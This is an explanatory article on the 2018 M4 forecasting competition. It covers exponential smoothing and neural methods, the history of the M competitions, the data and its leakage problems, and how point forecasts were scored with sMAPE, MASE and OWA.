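# The M4 forecasting competition: neural and statistical methods on yearly and monthly data

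## Forecasting methods and the competitions before M4

The M4 competition was an open forecasting contest that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018. Entrants had to forecast future values for 100,000 anonymised time series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly data from business, economics and demography. The winning entry combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a statistical technique from the 1940s and 1950s. Six entries used machine learning alone, and Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) reported in *The M4 Competition* that five of them failed to beat Naive2, a forecast that does little more than repeat the last value. Forecasters have argued ever since about how far that result applies beyond the six entries, partly because the size of the gaps between methods differed between yearly and monthly data.

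### Series and forecasts

A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, such as a country's population each year or a shop's sales each month. Its frequency is how often the observations come. Many series have a trend, a long-term rise or fall, and many have seasonality, a pattern that repeats with the calendar, like the jump in toy sales every December. Economic series also go through cycles. The textbook section *2.3 Time series patterns* explains that a cycle differs from seasonality because it has no fixed length, and that it usually lasts at least two years.

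A yearly series has no seasonality, because each observation covers all twelve months. Forecasters must still predict its trend and cycle, and the cycle is harder because its turning points don't follow the calendar. Monthly series often also have a seasonal pattern, which is more dependable than the cycle because next January will probably resemble the last few Januaries.

A point forecast is a single number for a future value. The horizon is the number of future steps to forecast, which in M4 was 6 years for yearly series and 18 months for monthly ones. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, usually 95%. It has to allow for the randomness of the outcome and for the chance that the forecaster has the wrong model or parameters. Forecasters tend to make their intervals too narrow. Free Range Statistics' *Forecast Combination* (2016)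 cites a study in which supposed 95% intervals contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time.

### Exponential smoothing

Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the technique to Robert G. Brown, an analyst who worked on tracking submarines for the US Navy from 1944. In the 1950s Brown adapted it to forecast demand for spare parts, where it had the practical advantage of needing far less stored data than a moving average. Charles Holt, working independently with support from the Office of Naval Research, devised a version for series with a trend.

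Simple exponential smoothing keeps one running number, the level $\ell_t$, and updates it whenever a new observation $y_t$ arrives. The forecast for $h$ steps ahead is the latest level, whatever $h$ is:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the newest observation has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The method is named for this exponential decay. With $\alpha = 1$, the method repeats the last value. In both cases the forecast is a flat line, which is a poor choice for a series that is clearly growing.

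Holt's method adds a second running number, the trend $b_t$, with a smoothing parameter $\beta$ of its own:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t$$

The forecast is now a straight line that continues for ever at the latest slope. Real growth seldom does that, and Holt's method tends to forecast too high at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie proposed a remedy in 1985, a damping parameter $\phi$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the trend a little more at every step:

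$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+\phi b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,\phi b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t$$

Setting $\phi = 1$ gives Holt's method, as Grabocka points out in *Exponential Smoothing*. Other sources may write these equations with different letters, and sometimes the equations themselves differ slightly. Gardner complains of "an appalling variety of notation" and mentions one well-known version in which the damping starts only at the second step ahead.

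A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a yearly series runs 100, 108, 112, 120, and take $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.8$, though in practice software chooses the parameters to make past errors small. Course notes from the University of Southampton suggest starting the recursions with the first level equal to the first observation and the first trend equal to zero. For Holt's method, the second year then has a level of $0.5 \times 108 + 0.5 \times (100 + 0) = 104$ and a trend of $0.5 \times (104 - 100) + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$. The third year has a level of 109 and a trend of 3.5, and the fourth a level of 116.25 and a trend of 5.375. Holt's forecast for the fifth year is $116.25 + 5.375 \approx 121.6$. By the same arithmetic, the damped method reaches a fourth-year level of 115.68 and a trend of 4.72, and simple smoothing reaches a level of 114.

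| Method | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 114.0 | 114.0 | 114.0 |
| Holt | 121.6 | 127.0 | 148.5 |
| Damped | 119.5 | 122.5 | 129.6 |
| Average of the three | 118.4 | 121.2 | 130.7 |

The forecasts differ by less than 8 one year ahead and by more than 34 six years ahead. Nearly all of the six-year gap comes from the methods' different assumptions about the trend. The damped forecast never exceeds 134.6 because the damping factors add up to at most 4. The table's last row matters for M4 because *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) describes the contest's main benchmark, Comb, as the simple average of these three methods.

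The equations above have no seasonal term. For monthly data, a forecaster can either remove the seasonal pattern, smooth what remains and then restore the pattern, or use the Holt-Winters version, which adds an equation to smooth the seasonal pattern.

### ARIMA, neural networks and LSTMs

The other classical family is ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA model usually works on the changes in a series rather than its values, and predicts the next change from a weighted sum of recent changes and forecast errors. The two families overlap. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as one ARIMA model, which SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* lists as ARIMA(0,1,1). Some statisticians used to dismiss exponential smoothing as a special case of ARIMA for that reason, but according to Gardner, smoothing has since turned out to be optimal for a broader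 class of models than ARIMA.

A neural network passes its inputs, here usually the recent values of a series, through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error. The textbook section *11.4 Neural network models* notes that a network without intermediate layers is equivalent to linear regression. Anything the network can do beyond regression therefore comes from those layers, which also add most of the weights that must be estimated from the data.

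A recurrent network processes a series one observation at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the earlier observations. In a plain recurrent network, the influence of early observations tends to fade during training. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a separate memory cell and trained gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. Slawek Smyl of Uber, who won M4, built the neural half of his method from LSTMs because they allow non-linear trends and learning across series (Smyl, 2020).

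### Local and global methods

The distinction between local and global methods matters as much in M4 as the one between statistical and neural methods. A local method fits its parameters separately to each series. Holt's method, run in the usual way on M4's 23,000 yearly series, produces 23,000 pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A global method fits one set of parameters jointly to many series, an approach the M4 literature also calls cross-learning.

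Exponential smoothing is normally local, meaning it is fitted to each series separately, while the successful neural forecasters are mostly global, meaning they are fitted across many series. Neither has to be, since one can train a small network on a single series or choose one $\alpha$ for a thousand series. Smyl's method combines local and global fitting. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, describe it as optimising some parameters within each series and others across series. The advantage of pooling is clearest when series are short. M4's shortest yearly series have 13 observations, which is enough to fit two or three smoothing parameters but far too few to fit the thousands of weights in an ordinary network without help from other series.

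### From the 1979 quarrel to M3

The competitions grew out of an argument about whether sophisticated models forecast better than simple ones. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared methods on 106 series and found that combining forecasts improved accuracy. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* recounts that some statisticians reacted badly. They argued that if a series has one true model, forecasters should find it, and that averaging its forecasts with those of a wrong model can only do harm. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple methods did well and ARIMA did not. Chris Chatfield, one of the discussants, suspected that the fault lay with the analysts rather than the models: "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Box-Jenkins is the standard procedure for building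 ARIMA models.

That objection was fair in principle, since a method that requires skill can fail in unskilled hands. Makridakis and Hibon answered it by letting other people do the forecasting. Their next competition, now known as M1 or the M-Competition, used 1,001 series, and its results appeared in 1982. Hyndman considers it the first true forecasting competition because anyone could enter. It compared 15 methods and nine variations on them, some only on a subsample of 111 series because they took so much labour. The main finding was that sophisticated methods did not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. Combinations of methods did better on average than the methods they combined. The ranking of methods changed with the measure of error, and accuracy depended on the forecast horizon, which are both reasons not to name any one method the best. Newbold, for one, objected in 1983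 to using a single competition to settle such a complex question.

M2, whose results were published in 1993, had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six from the American economy. The forecasters worked in real time and could use their own judgement, put questions to the companies and revise their approach after seeing the first round's results. The organisers still reported essentially the same results as in 1982. With so few series this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 1982 result was not due only to forecasting mechanically and without context.

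M3 returned to the earlier format with 24 methods and 3,003 series, of which 645 were yearly and 1,428 monthly. Makridakis and Hibon published the results in 2000 and concluded that the results confirmed the earlier findings, including that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. The winner was the Theta method, which was new and had a hard-to-follow description. Hyndman and Billah later showed that it amounts to averaging a straight-line fit with a form of simple exponential smoothing. ForecastPro, a commercial package that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series, was close behind. Hyndman remarks that neither method looked simple at the time, so the organisers stated their conclusion more strongly than the evidence justified.

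The margins were also narrow. On sMAPE, a percentage measure of error, Theta averaged 13.01 and ForecastPro 13.19, while ForecastPro restricted to ARIMA models scored 14.01. On the ordinary percentage error, another package, ForecastX, slightly outperformed Theta, as the 1982 finding about error measures would suggest. Theta nevertheless became the benchmark that later methods tried to beat. Petropoulos recalls celebrating when a method in M4 finally improved on Theta's sMAPE of 13.85% for the M3 monthly series.

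The organisers of M3 had hoped to attract neural network researchers, but only one took part, and that entry did relatively poorly. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a follow-up, NN3, on 111 monthly series from M3. It drew more than 60 algorithms, but Hyndman reports that none outperformed the original M3 contestants. He argues that the series were too short, since the longest had 126 observations, "simply not enough data to fit a good neural network model". This is convincing for local networks, which are each fitted to a single series, but much less so for a global network, which can learn from every series in the collection, although that approach had little scope with only 111 series.

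### What M4 added

By 2018 the M3 data had been in use for almost twenty years, and Petropoulos and Makridakis thought that forecasters had begun to overfit them, in some cases by choosing settings to suit the known outcomes. M4 supplied new data, with about 33 times as many series as M3, and added weekly, daily and hourly series to the yearly, quarterly and monthly ones. The organisers also wanted to include machine learning methods, which they listed in their 2018 paper as one of three ways in which M4 extended the earlier competitions. In March 2018, while M4 was running, Makridakis and two colleagues published a study in which machine learning methods performed poorly on M3 data.

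M4 was the first M competition to score prediction intervals, which it set at the 95% level. Hyndman, who had pressed the organisers about the design, welcomed this as a start but said it would be more informative to score the whole forecast distribution, as the energy-demand competition GEFCom2014 had done.

The last change was to publish code so that people could trust the results. R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017) announced that the organisers had put code for the benchmark methods on GitHub and would require most competitors to post theirs. Most did, and the organisers replicated the majority of the submitted forecasts.

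## The 100,000 series and the rules

The contest grew out of a rejected paper. In Foresight's *M4 Competition*, the notice that opened registration, Makridakis says the journal *Neural Networks* turned down a comparison of machine learning and statistical methods that he had written with two colleagues. The editor replied that newer machine learning models had already beaten the statistical ones on the same data. Makridakis asked repeatedly which studies had shown this, got no answer, and announced M4 to "set the record straight". This grievance meant he was not a neutral organiser, so it matters that entrants forecast without seeing the values they would be scored on and that most of them had to publish their code.

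### Rules, prizes and entries

*M4 Forecasting Competition* (Hyndman, 2017) objected to the first version of the rules. As Hyndman read them, they covered only yearly, quarterly and monthly data, let entrants submit an executable file instead of code, and provided no leaderboard where entrants could follow their scores and improve. The next day, Hyndman posted Makridakis's reply, which said that the data would also include higher frequencies and that requiring source code would deter anyone who hoped to use a method on the stock market. Makridakis had also considered rounds of real-time forecasting but decided against them so that people who couldn't take part full-time could still enter. The final rules met Hyndman's first two objections but not the third. Without a leaderboard, entrants had to test their methods by withholding the end of each training series and forecasting it.

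The organisers released the hidden outcomes on 4 July 2018, five weeks after entries closed, and the prizes totalled €27,000, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. In February the prize fund was €25,000, and Uber, whose employee later won the competition, had just agreed to sponsor a student prize, according to the Institute For the Future's *M4 Competition* (2018).

Petropoulos and Makridakis count 49 entries. The full results paper by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos covers 61 methods because it includes benchmarks and standard methods that the organisers ran. Agathangelou and colleagues count only 18 entrants who supplied prediction intervals for every series.

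The organisers replicated a majority of the entries, but some of these replications were probably only partial, because Petropoulos and Makridakis write in their conclusions to the journal issue on M4 that almost half of the entries were fully replicated. The fully replicated entries include the top nine, which matter most.

### How the organisers chose the series

Agathangelou and colleagues report that the organisers drew the series at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017, four days before the competition started. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) lists the conditions for inclusion: no missing values, no intermittent series (those with many zeros, like the demand for a spare part), and more than three full seasonal cycles of data, though weekly series needed only 80 observations. The organisers also seem to have fixed the number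 of series for each frequency in advance, since a simple random draw would be unlikely to produce such round totals.

The table uses figures from *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019). Castle, Doornik and Hendry, economists at Oxford, also entered the contest. The lengths are counts of training observations and exclude the hidden values.

| Frequency | Series | Share of total | Shortest | Longest | Horizon |
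|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 23.0% | 13 | 835 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 24.0% | 16 | 866 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 48.0% | 42 | 2,794 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.4% | 80 | 2,597 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 4.2% | 93 | 9,919 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.4% | 700 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, so they dominate the overall ranking. A complete entry needed about 1.28 million point forecasts, two thirds of them monthly. The yearly horizon is four times as long as the monthly one in calendar time, so errors from a wrong assumption about the trend can grow for much longer in the yearly data.

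The longest series are atypical. One yearly series has 835 observations, which would have to begin in the twelfth century if the series really is yearly. Castle and colleagues treat 28 observations as representative of the yearly data, and their method ignores data more than 40 years old by default.

The organisers sorted the series into six domains, where micro and macro stand for microeconomic and macroeconomic data. Institute For the Future gives the counts:

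| Domain | Yearly | Monthly | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 6,538 | 10,975 | 25,121 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 10,987 | 24,534 |
| Macro | 3,903 | 10,016 | 19,402 |
| Industry | 3,716 | 10,017 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 5,728 | 8,708 |
| Other | 1,236 | 277 | 3,437 |

Topics within these domains include tourism, trade, wages, property, transport and natural resources. The mix of domains varies by frequency. Micro and finance series make up 57% of the yearly data but 46% of the monthly data, while demographic series make up 5% of the yearly data and 12% of the monthly data. Differences between yearly and monthly results may therefore be partly due to subject matter as well as frequency.

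### What the yearly and monthly series look like

To measure how persistent the series are, Castle and colleagues fitted the same small model to each one:

$$\log y_t = \mu + \rho \log y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\rho$ determines how long its effect lasts. If $\rho$ is 0.5, half of the shock remains after one step and less than 2% after six. If $\rho$ is 1 (a unit root), the whole shock stays in the series permanently, and the series has no normal level to return to. The estimates cluster near 1 at every frequency. This makes Naive2 hard to beat, because the latest value of such a series contains most of the information that past values provide about its future level.

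Yearly series also tend to grow. Castle and colleagues designed artificial series to imitate them, and with the settings that fitted best, the logarithm of a series, $x_t$, moves as follows:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g + \sigma(\varepsilon_t + \delta_t)$$

The growth rate $g$ differs between series, with a mean of 3% a year and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The size of ordinary shocks, $\sigma$, is about 6% in a typical series. The term $\delta_t$ is zero in 99 years out of 100 and otherwise adds a jump at least five times as large as $\sigma$. At that rate, roughly one series in four would contain a jump in 28 years. The artificial series closely match the real ones in average growth, the variability of that growth, and persistence, although a few M4 series have breaks too large for the simulation to produce.

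The trend is the hard part of yearly forecasting. Even without jumps, a growth rate estimated from 28 years of data with 6% shocks has a standard error of about one percentage point, and that error accumulates over six years. Castle and colleagues recommend damping trends, which they count among the features shared by successful methods in M3 and M4.

Monthly series are about as persistent, and many are also seasonal, though how many depends on the test. The code for M4's benchmarks checks the correlation between values twelve months apart and removes a seasonal pattern if that correlation is significant at the 10% level. But in a highly persistent series, values a year apart are similar even without a seasonal pattern. When Castle and colleagues ran the test on changes in the logarithm instead, fewer series counted as seasonal. Naive2 and Comb therefore adjust some monthly series that need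 no adjustment, which probably makes their monthly forecasts slightly less accurate but can't affect their yearly ones.

Hyndman expected any difference between methods to be statistically significant with 100,000 series, but Castle and colleagues found reason to doubt this. They moved the forecast date back one year at a time and recalculated the one-year-ahead errors of several simple methods. From one date to another, the average errors varied about as much for M4's 23,000 yearly series as for M3's 645, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed. This is likely because many economic series go through the same booms and slumps, so each added series provides less new evidence than an independent one would.

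### Missing dates and misaligned periods

The organisers gave entrants the frequency and domain of each series but withheld its name and dates. Hiding the names made sense because the "future" values already existed and anyone who recognised a series could have looked them up. But Castle and colleagues point out that withholding this information also prevented entrants from using subject knowledge or judgement. An entrant could not tell whether a series stopped just before the 2008 financial crisis, or whether a daily series had five or seven observations a week. Entrants also could not use multivariate methods, which use several series to predict one another, because the series covered different periods and nobody knew how to line them up.

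The second problem was that the series covered different periods, so one could reveal another's hidden outcomes. For example, if two funds track the same share index, and the data for one end in March while those for the other run to December, the second series contains almost exactly the values withheld from the first. An entrant who matches the two can "forecast" April using data from April, which a real forecaster would not have.

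A team of 24 students and an instructor at the University of Tartu in Estonia used such matches in the daily data, without knowing which of them drew on future data. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes their method, which they called the correlator. It took the last 14 values of a series and searched all the daily series for a 14-day stretch that had a correlation of at least 0.9999 with them. If it found one, it rescaled the 14 days that followed and used them as the forecast, unless they fluctuated implausibly. For all other series, the team used the median of five statistical forecasts.

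The correlator found a match for 518 of the 4,227 daily series. On those series it scored 0.092 by OWA, M4's overall error measure, where lower is better and the naive forecast scores 1. Across all daily series, the five statistical methods alone scored 0.995 and the full method scored 0.903. The team's submitted version scored 0.930 and took second place for daily data, despite two bugs, one of which restricted the correlator to the first half of the daily series.

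Once the organisers had published the start dates, Ingel and colleagues could check where the copied values came from. Only 26% of the matches used data from the future. With the correlator restricted to the past, the full method scored 0.917, so about 85% of the gain remained. This is also suspicious, because past stretches of one series should not predict another almost perfectly. The team found 1,004 daily series that matched long stretches of some series in the collection, occasionally over thousands of days. Some series repeated themselves, and the team could turn one series into another by cutting it into three pieces and rearranging them. The team suspects duplicated data, scrambled segments and wrong start dates, probably inherited from the source databases.

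The yearly and monthly data look much cleaner by this test. The correlator found matches for only 178 yearly series (0.8%) and 1,357 monthly ones (2.8%), and its forecasts for them were much less accurate, with OWA scores of 0.444 and 0.580. Even perfect forecasts for all the matched monthly series would lower the average monthly error by only about 3%, if those series are typical. But the search detects only near-copies. A global method trained on all the series might also learn from a recession that falls in the training data of some series and in the hidden period of others. Castle and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to test such methods on simulated, independent series. The risk applies to any global method, including the neural half of the winning entry, and the Tartu figures put no upper limit on it.

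Ingel and colleagues asked future organisers to publish the dates. *M4*, a data set for the programming language R, now includes the start dates of the M4 series, though the Tartu findings suggest that some may be wrong. But publishing dates during a contest would make it easier to identify a series and find its outcomes. In *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) propose avoiding this problem by naming the series and collecting new forecasts every two or three months, before the outcomes exist. This is close to the real-time design that Makridakis had rejected as impractical.

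### Do the data represent real forecasting?

Makridakis wanted M4 "to represent the real world as much as possible", but several business forecasters found it unlike their own work. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, write that at Google they mostly deal with daily, hourly or even five-minute data, and they wonder why M4 had so many monthly series. Their series often form hierarchies, such as products within regions, and nearly always come with other information, such as the weather, which may be more useful than the series' past values. Nikolopoulos and colleagues object most strongly to the lack of intermittent series. They claim that 60% of the items in any warehouse have intermittent demand, but they cite no source.

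Fry and Brundage compared M4 with 145,000 daily series of Wikipedia page views from a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The Wikipedia series had weaker seasonality and much higher spectral entropy, a measure that is low when regular patterns dominate a series and high when it resembles noise. A recurrent neural network won that contest, and Fry and Brundage suggest that the data may explain why machine learning did better there than in M4. But the two contests also differed in their rules and entrants, and a single comparison cannot separate these causes.

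The organisers studied this question in Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues (2020), *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?* They described each series by a handful of features. Bojer and Meldgaard, who used a similar method, list six: spectral entropy, strength of trend, strength of seasonality, length of the seasonal cycle, correlation between neighbouring values, and a parameter that indicates whether the variance stays constant. Principal component analysis then compresses the features into two coordinates, so that each series becomes a point on a map and datasets can be compared by where their points fall. Spiliotis and colleagues concluded that many popular benchmark datasets may deviate from reality. Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, writes that M3 was similar to M4 but that other standard datasets differed in important respects.

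This result cannot settle the dispute. The study uses M4 to represent the real world, so it can show that another dataset differs from M4, but not that M4 is representative. Bojer and Meldgaard used outside data, placing six Kaggle datasets on the same kind of map, and found that most had higher entropy than M4. In four of the six, more than 98% of the series were at least partly intermittent. Bojer and Meldgaard still judged that M4 covered a significant part of the map. Their sample is narrow, since four of the six datasets come from retailers and none has yearly or monthly data.

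Fildes gives an example of how much a method's results can differ between datasets. Automatic exponential smoothing had an average percentage error of 1.7% on M4's daily micro series and 11.1% on 2,000 daily retail series. One day ahead, it beat a seasonal naive forecast by 15% in M4 and by 27% in the retail data. Fildes therefore advises companies to use M4 to shortlist methods and then to run a contest on their own data.

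Petropoulos and Makridakis reply that no competition can fully represent reality, and they compare competitions to laboratory experiments, which can be useful without being realistic. According to Bojer and Meldgaard, the organisers also accepted the criticism about high-frequency data and outside information and announced M5 in response. M5 included intermittent series (*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, 2021). These objections are weaker for yearly and monthly data than for M4 as a whole. A ministry that forecasts population or industrial output works with series much like M4's, though it knows what its own series measure and when they begin.

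## How point forecasts were scored

The organisers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), which compares a method's errors with those of Naive2. OWA combines two older measures, sMAPE and MASE. Both put errors on a common scale, which is necessary because M4's series come in different units and an error of 50 may be trivial for one series and large for another.

### sMAPE and MASE

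The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each error by the mean of the outcome $y_t$ and the forecast $\hat{y}_t$. For a series with $T$ training observations and a horizon of $h$ steps:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|)/2}$$

The ordinary percentage error divides by the outcome alone, so it becomes very large when the outcome is close to zero and changes if the outcome and the forecast are swapped. In 1993 Makridakis proposed the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which can't exceed 200%, to deal with both problems.

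Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides the average error by the average change in the training data over $m$ steps:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+h}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The organisers set $m$ to 12 for monthly series, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for the rest. The denominator for a monthly series is therefore the average error from using the value a year earlier as the forecast. Castle and colleagues learned these values only after the contest. This matters most for weekly data, where 52 would have been a natural guess.

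Suppose a yearly series runs 100, 110, 120, 130, and the next two outcomes are 140 and 150. A method forecasts 135 and 140, while Naive2 repeats the last value.

| | Outcome | Method's forecast | Error | sMAPE term | Naive2's forecast | Error | sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 140 | 135 | 5 | 3.64% | 130 | 10 | 7.41% |
| Year 6 | 150 | 140 | 10 | 6.90% | 130 | 20 | 14.29% |
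| Average | | | 7.5 | 5.27% | | 15 | 10.85% |

The training series changes by 10 each year, so MASE is 7.5/10 = 0.75 for the method and 15/10 = 1.5 for Naive2. Naive2 scores above 1 here because the denominator measures one-year changes, while the forecasts extend two years ahead. A MASE above 1 therefore does not mean that a method was less accurate than Naive2.

### OWA and the order of averaging

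OWA is the mean of two ratios. The bars stand for averages over all the series:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

With the single series above, OWA is (5.27/10.85 + 0.75/1.5)/2, or about 0.49, so the method's errors are roughly half of Naive2's.

The organisers averaged each measure over all the series before taking the ratios to Naive2, and this order affects the result. Suppose a method has a MASE of 2 on one series, where Naive2 has 1, and a MASE of 5 on another, where Naive2 has 10. The ratio of the averages is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, so the method comfortably beats Naive2. Averaging the two series' ratios would instead give (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, which would make the method clearly worse than Naive2.

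M4 averaged errors across series before dividing by Naive2's averages. This avoids the enormous ratios that dividing series by series would produce when Naive2 was almost exactly right by luck, but it gives more weight to series with large errors. It also means that the overall OWA isn't an average of the yearly, quarterly and monthly OWAs, since each of those is calculated with its own Naive2 averages.

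### Naive2 and the other benchmarks

For yearly data, Naive2 is just the last observation repeated. For monthly data, the benchmark code first tests for a seasonal pattern. Let $r_k$ be the correlation between a series and itself $k$ months earlier. The code treats the series as seasonal if

$$\frac{T\,r_{12}^2}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{11}r_k^2} > 2.71$$

The threshold corresponds to a significance level of 10%. The test can classify a series as seasonal merely because it is persistent. For example, if the autocorrelations of a 200-month series fall evenly from 0.97 at one month to 0.64 at twelve, the statistic is about 5.1 and the series counts as seasonal, even though its autocorrelations don't rise at twelve months.

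If the series passes the test, the code divides each value by a centred twelve-month moving average, averages the ratios for each calendar month, and rescales the twelve factors so that their mean is 1. It then divides the series by these factors, carries the last adjusted value forward, and multiplies it by the factor for each forecast month. For example, suppose the November factor is 0.9 and the December factor is 1.3. If the series ends in November at 90, the adjusted value is 90 / 0.9 = 100, and the December forecast is 100 × 1.3 = 130.

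The README of *M4 methods*, a repository of the contest's code and data, counts ten benchmarks and two "standards of comparison". The standards are automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA. These are the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Naive1 | Last value repeated |
| NaiveS | Value from the same season one cycle earlier |
| Naive2 | Last seasonally adjusted value, with the seasonal pattern put back |
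| SES | Simple exponential smoothing |
| Holt | Exponential smoothing with a straight-line trend |
| Damped | Exponential smoothing with a damped trend |
| Comb | Average of SES, Holt and Damped |
| Theta | Average of a straight-line fit and a form of simple smoothing |
| MLP | Basic feed-forward neural network |
| RNN | Basic recurrent neural network |

On yearly data the three naive methods are identical. They are also weak benchmarks there, because a flat line falls behind any series that keeps growing, and a method can beat it by adding a modest trend. Comb already contains such a trend, which is why it was the benchmark to beat. Averages of simple methods, like Comb, had also done well in every earlier M competition. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), a later review of how to design these contests, recommends simple combinations as benchmarks,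 along with past winners such as Theta.

### How much the monthly series count

Yearly and monthly series had almost equal influence on the final ranking, although monthly series make up 48% of M4 and yearly series 23%. Monthly accuracy counts roughly twice as much as yearly accuracy in sMAPE, but not in MASE, because yearly series have much higher MASE scores. Card, the method that Castle and colleagues entered, had an average MASE of 3.26 on yearly data and 0.93 on monthly data, so yearly series accounted for 46% of its overall MASE and monthly series for only 27%. In OWA, which combines the two measures, a 10% cut in Card's yearly errors would have lowered its score by about 3.6%, and a 10% cut in its monthly errors by about 4.0%.

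Much of this difference comes from the definition of MASE rather than the difficulty of the data. The yearly denominator is the typical change over one year, while the forecasts extend up to six years ahead. The monthly denominator is the typical change over twelve months, and the forecasts extend up to eighteen months ahead. If every series were a random walk, with independent steps of constant size, Naive2 would score about 1.8 on the yearly data and 0.85 on the monthly data. It is therefore meaningless to compare a yearly MASE with a monthly one, though MASE can still be used to compare methods at the same frequency.

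Growth raises MASE further, because when a series grows by a few percent a year, its early changes are small in absolute terms and shrink the denominator. Castle and colleagues showed this with artificial yearly series. With 28 training observations, the Theta method had an sMAPE of 16.6% and a MASE of 4.0. With 250 observations, of which Theta used the last 40, sMAPE barely changed, at 17.1%, but MASE rose to 23.3. M4 has few yearly series that long, but each one that kept growing could outweigh several ordinary series in the average.

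### What the scores reward

Despite its name, sMAPE is not symmetric. If the outcome is $\mu$ and the forecast misses by $\delta$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\mu$, then

$$\text{too high: } \frac{2\delta}{2\mu+\delta} \;<\; \text{too low: } \frac{2\delta}{2\mu-\delta}$$

because the higher forecast also makes the denominator bigger. For an outcome of 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. Castle and colleagues, who give this proof, note that other forecasters had pointed out the bias by 1999. With errors of the size common in M4 it is milder. A miss of 13 on an outcome of 100 costs 12.2% if the forecast is too high and 13.9% if it is too low.

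Whether this is a defect depends on which misses should count as equal. sMAPE treats equal ratios equally, so forecasts of 200 and 50 for an outcome of 100 both score 67%. This suits series that grow by percentages, as most of M4's yearly series do. sMAPE also depends on where the zero of the scale lies, which is more awkward. If we add 1,000 to every number in the worked example, the errors and the MASE of 0.75 stay the same, but sMAPE drops from 5.27% to 0.66%. A series far above zero therefore has little effect on the average sMAPE, however badly a method forecasts its movements.

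A forecast near the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, scores best on both measures. The denominator of MASE doesn't depend on the forecast, so raising a forecast slightly reduces the error if the outcome turns out higher and increases it by the same amount if the outcome turns out lower. The expected error is therefore lowest at the median, where the two chances are equal. For sMAPE, the best forecast is exactly the median if the logarithm of the outcome has a symmetric distribution, and is usually close to it otherwise.

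In an invited commentary on M4, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), Stephan Kolassa explained that the best point forecast depends on how error is measured. A forecaster's beliefs about the future form a whole distribution, and a point forecast reduces it to one number. Suppose sales next year will be 100, 110 or 180, each with a probability of one third. The median is 110 and the mean is 130. A forecast of 110 has the lower expected absolute error, 26.7 against 33.3, but a forecast of 130 has the lower expected squared error, 1,267 against 1,667. Scoring by absolute error therefore favors the forecast of 110, even though both forecasts come from the same beliefs about sales.

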